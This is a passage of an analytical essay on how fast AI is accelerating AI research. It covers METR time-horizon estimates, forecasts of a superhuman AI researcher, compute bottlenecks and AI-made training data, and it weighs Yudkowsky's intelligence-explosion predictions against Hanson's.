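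Those results are much less impressive than scores on prepared tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured task length by how long a skilled human would take, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Agents at OpenAI succeeded about half the time on tasks roughly a ninth as long.

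Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on test scores badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the error is growing. He is right that a 27-hour result on a tidy task does not mean an agent can do three days of a researcher's work. But OpenAI's figures also doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks, and a company can speed up its research without automating all of it.

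AI models seem particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing which question to investigate is a large part of research, and a computer can't check that choice the way it can check a program.

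### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.7.) Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have only the AI than only the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

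Lifland and colleagues tried several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure. The results agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on data from one company, much of it secret. An error in METR's estimate would shift several of the results at once.

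Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. For example, suppose research speed doubles each time AI makes as much progress as used to take two years. Anthropic made the latest such advance in one year, so the next would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on. All the later advances together would take a year.

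The example assumes that each step needs no more research than the last. If each step needs twice as much as the one before, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, and every step takes a year. Both rates of increase are uncertain, and a modest error in either changes the forecast from months to decades.

Other forecasters who take the scenario seriously are less confident. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Ege Erdil, an economist of AI, is much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He has argued for years that more thinking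 achieves little in research unless compute, data and equipment grow too.

None of these forecasts settles who would be ahead. Even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, several companies might reach that point within a few months of one another, though a lead of a few months would then matter much more than it does now.

Companies could also choose to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked all the leading laboratories to do so. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive and the American president did not. A joint slowdown would shrink the leader's advantage by slowing everyone's growth, but a company that slowed down alone would give its rivals time to overtake it.

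### Whether compute for experiments limits the gain

AIs that do research can produce ideas and code far faster than a laboratory can test them. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten large experiments a week. If an AI designs a thousand a week, the laboratory can still run only ten, but the AI can help by choosing better ones. If one experiment in ten used to give a useful result, perfect choices would make research ten times as fast. To go faster still, the laboratory would need more chips, or experiments that yield as much information with less computation.

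The same limit applies to a single researcher's day. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed why Anthropic's staff might not produce proportionally more research when they produce much more code. A reader commenting on his post considered a researcher who spent half their time coding and had to do an hour of other work for every hour of coding. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work, and output would at most double.

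Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. People may also overestimate how much a new tool helps. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a stricter measure of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to value having Mythos as much as having no AI but staff who did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay called such a gain very unlikely.

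In OpenAI's survey, researchers said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep their coding agents for three months. So a team with agents and 70% of its compute would be about as well off as a team with all its compute and no agents. That benefit is substantial, but far smaller than a factor of 12. The researchers would also give up a smaller share of compute than of staff, which suggests that chips are scarcer than people.

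In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace compute, using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, labour and compute could easily replace each other, which would let AI researchers speed up progress a great deal without more chips. The other version accounted for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of leading models, and in it labour and compute could hardly replace each other at all. Both versions used the same data, so it is not possible to tell from the data which is right.

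METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. This is evidence against a hard limit nearby, but thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Experiments that use less compute may not remove the need for chips, since they can miss an advance whose benefits depend on scale, like the transformer.

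If compute limits research, a small team with a brilliant idea will struggle to outgrow everyone else, as Hanson would expect. But the company with the most chips could run the most experiments, and its rivals could not copy that advantage by reading its papers. If compute isn't much of a limit, AIs that do research can greatly speed up both the leader's progress and its rivals' copying.

### AI-made training material

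Developers today can buy much of their training material from suppliers who also serve their rivals. A developer could instead keep its best model private and use it to produce such material, by writing worked solutions, inventing practice tasks and grading the results. Rivals could not then buy the same material from a supplier.

AI-made solutions already work as training data. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on R1's reasoning, and a company with the best teacher model can make examples that its rivals can't. AI-made tasks are less promising so far. METR tried and failed to get useful tests from models. Those tests were for evaluation, but a good training task also needs a problem worth solving and a grader that the model can't fool, and few subjects offer both as readily as Go.

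Records of research may matter more. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay. An agent that tries a new training method leaves a record of what it attempted, what failed and how somebody fixed it. These records are content in Hanson's sense, since the next model could learn from them what to try. Nobody else can buy them, and the developer that automates the most research collects them fastest. No public experiment shows how much training on them improves a model's research, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

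### Yudkowsky's list of what should not happen

In his December 2008 post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky said his analysis ruled out three outcomes, including an AI that rewrites itself in an improvised way, climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, and then gets stuck. Nobody has tested this prediction, since Eurisko got stuck far below human level and people still direct the training of today's models.

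The second was smooth progress past human level. Programmers, not the AI, bring a system up to roughly human ability, then to that of a very smart human, then somewhat beyond. The system keeps improving steadily without understanding its own workings or setting off an intelligence explosion. Mathematics has followed much of this path. In 2024 two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at a school olympiad. By 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no intelligence explosion had followed.

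But Yudkowsky was writing about general ability, and by December 2026 models still lacked the judgement to design a useful test for METR. Their progress is no longer quite steady either, if Anthropic's has really doubled in speed. So this outcome has not happened yet, though events have come closer to it than he would have expected. He thought it possible but unlikely that people without deep insight would push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, and said it would count against him to some degree if they did. Language models have roughly followed that course, and in some subjects they have gone well beyond average human ability.

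The third was the economy he took Hanson to expect, in which specialised AI systems trade with one another and none is more capable overall than a person. The specialisation part looks wrong, because one language model can write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions. The part about sharing looks much more accurate, because developers copy designs, buy tasks from the same suppliers and distil one another's models, and several of them have improved quickly at the same time.

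The second item is the one that could be tested in the next few years. If AI systems come to outperform experts at nearly everything, including AI research, and progress continues at roughly its present pace, Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement will be wrong. If progress instead becomes ten times as fast, he will be right about the intelligence explosion, but Hanson could still be right about who takes part in it.
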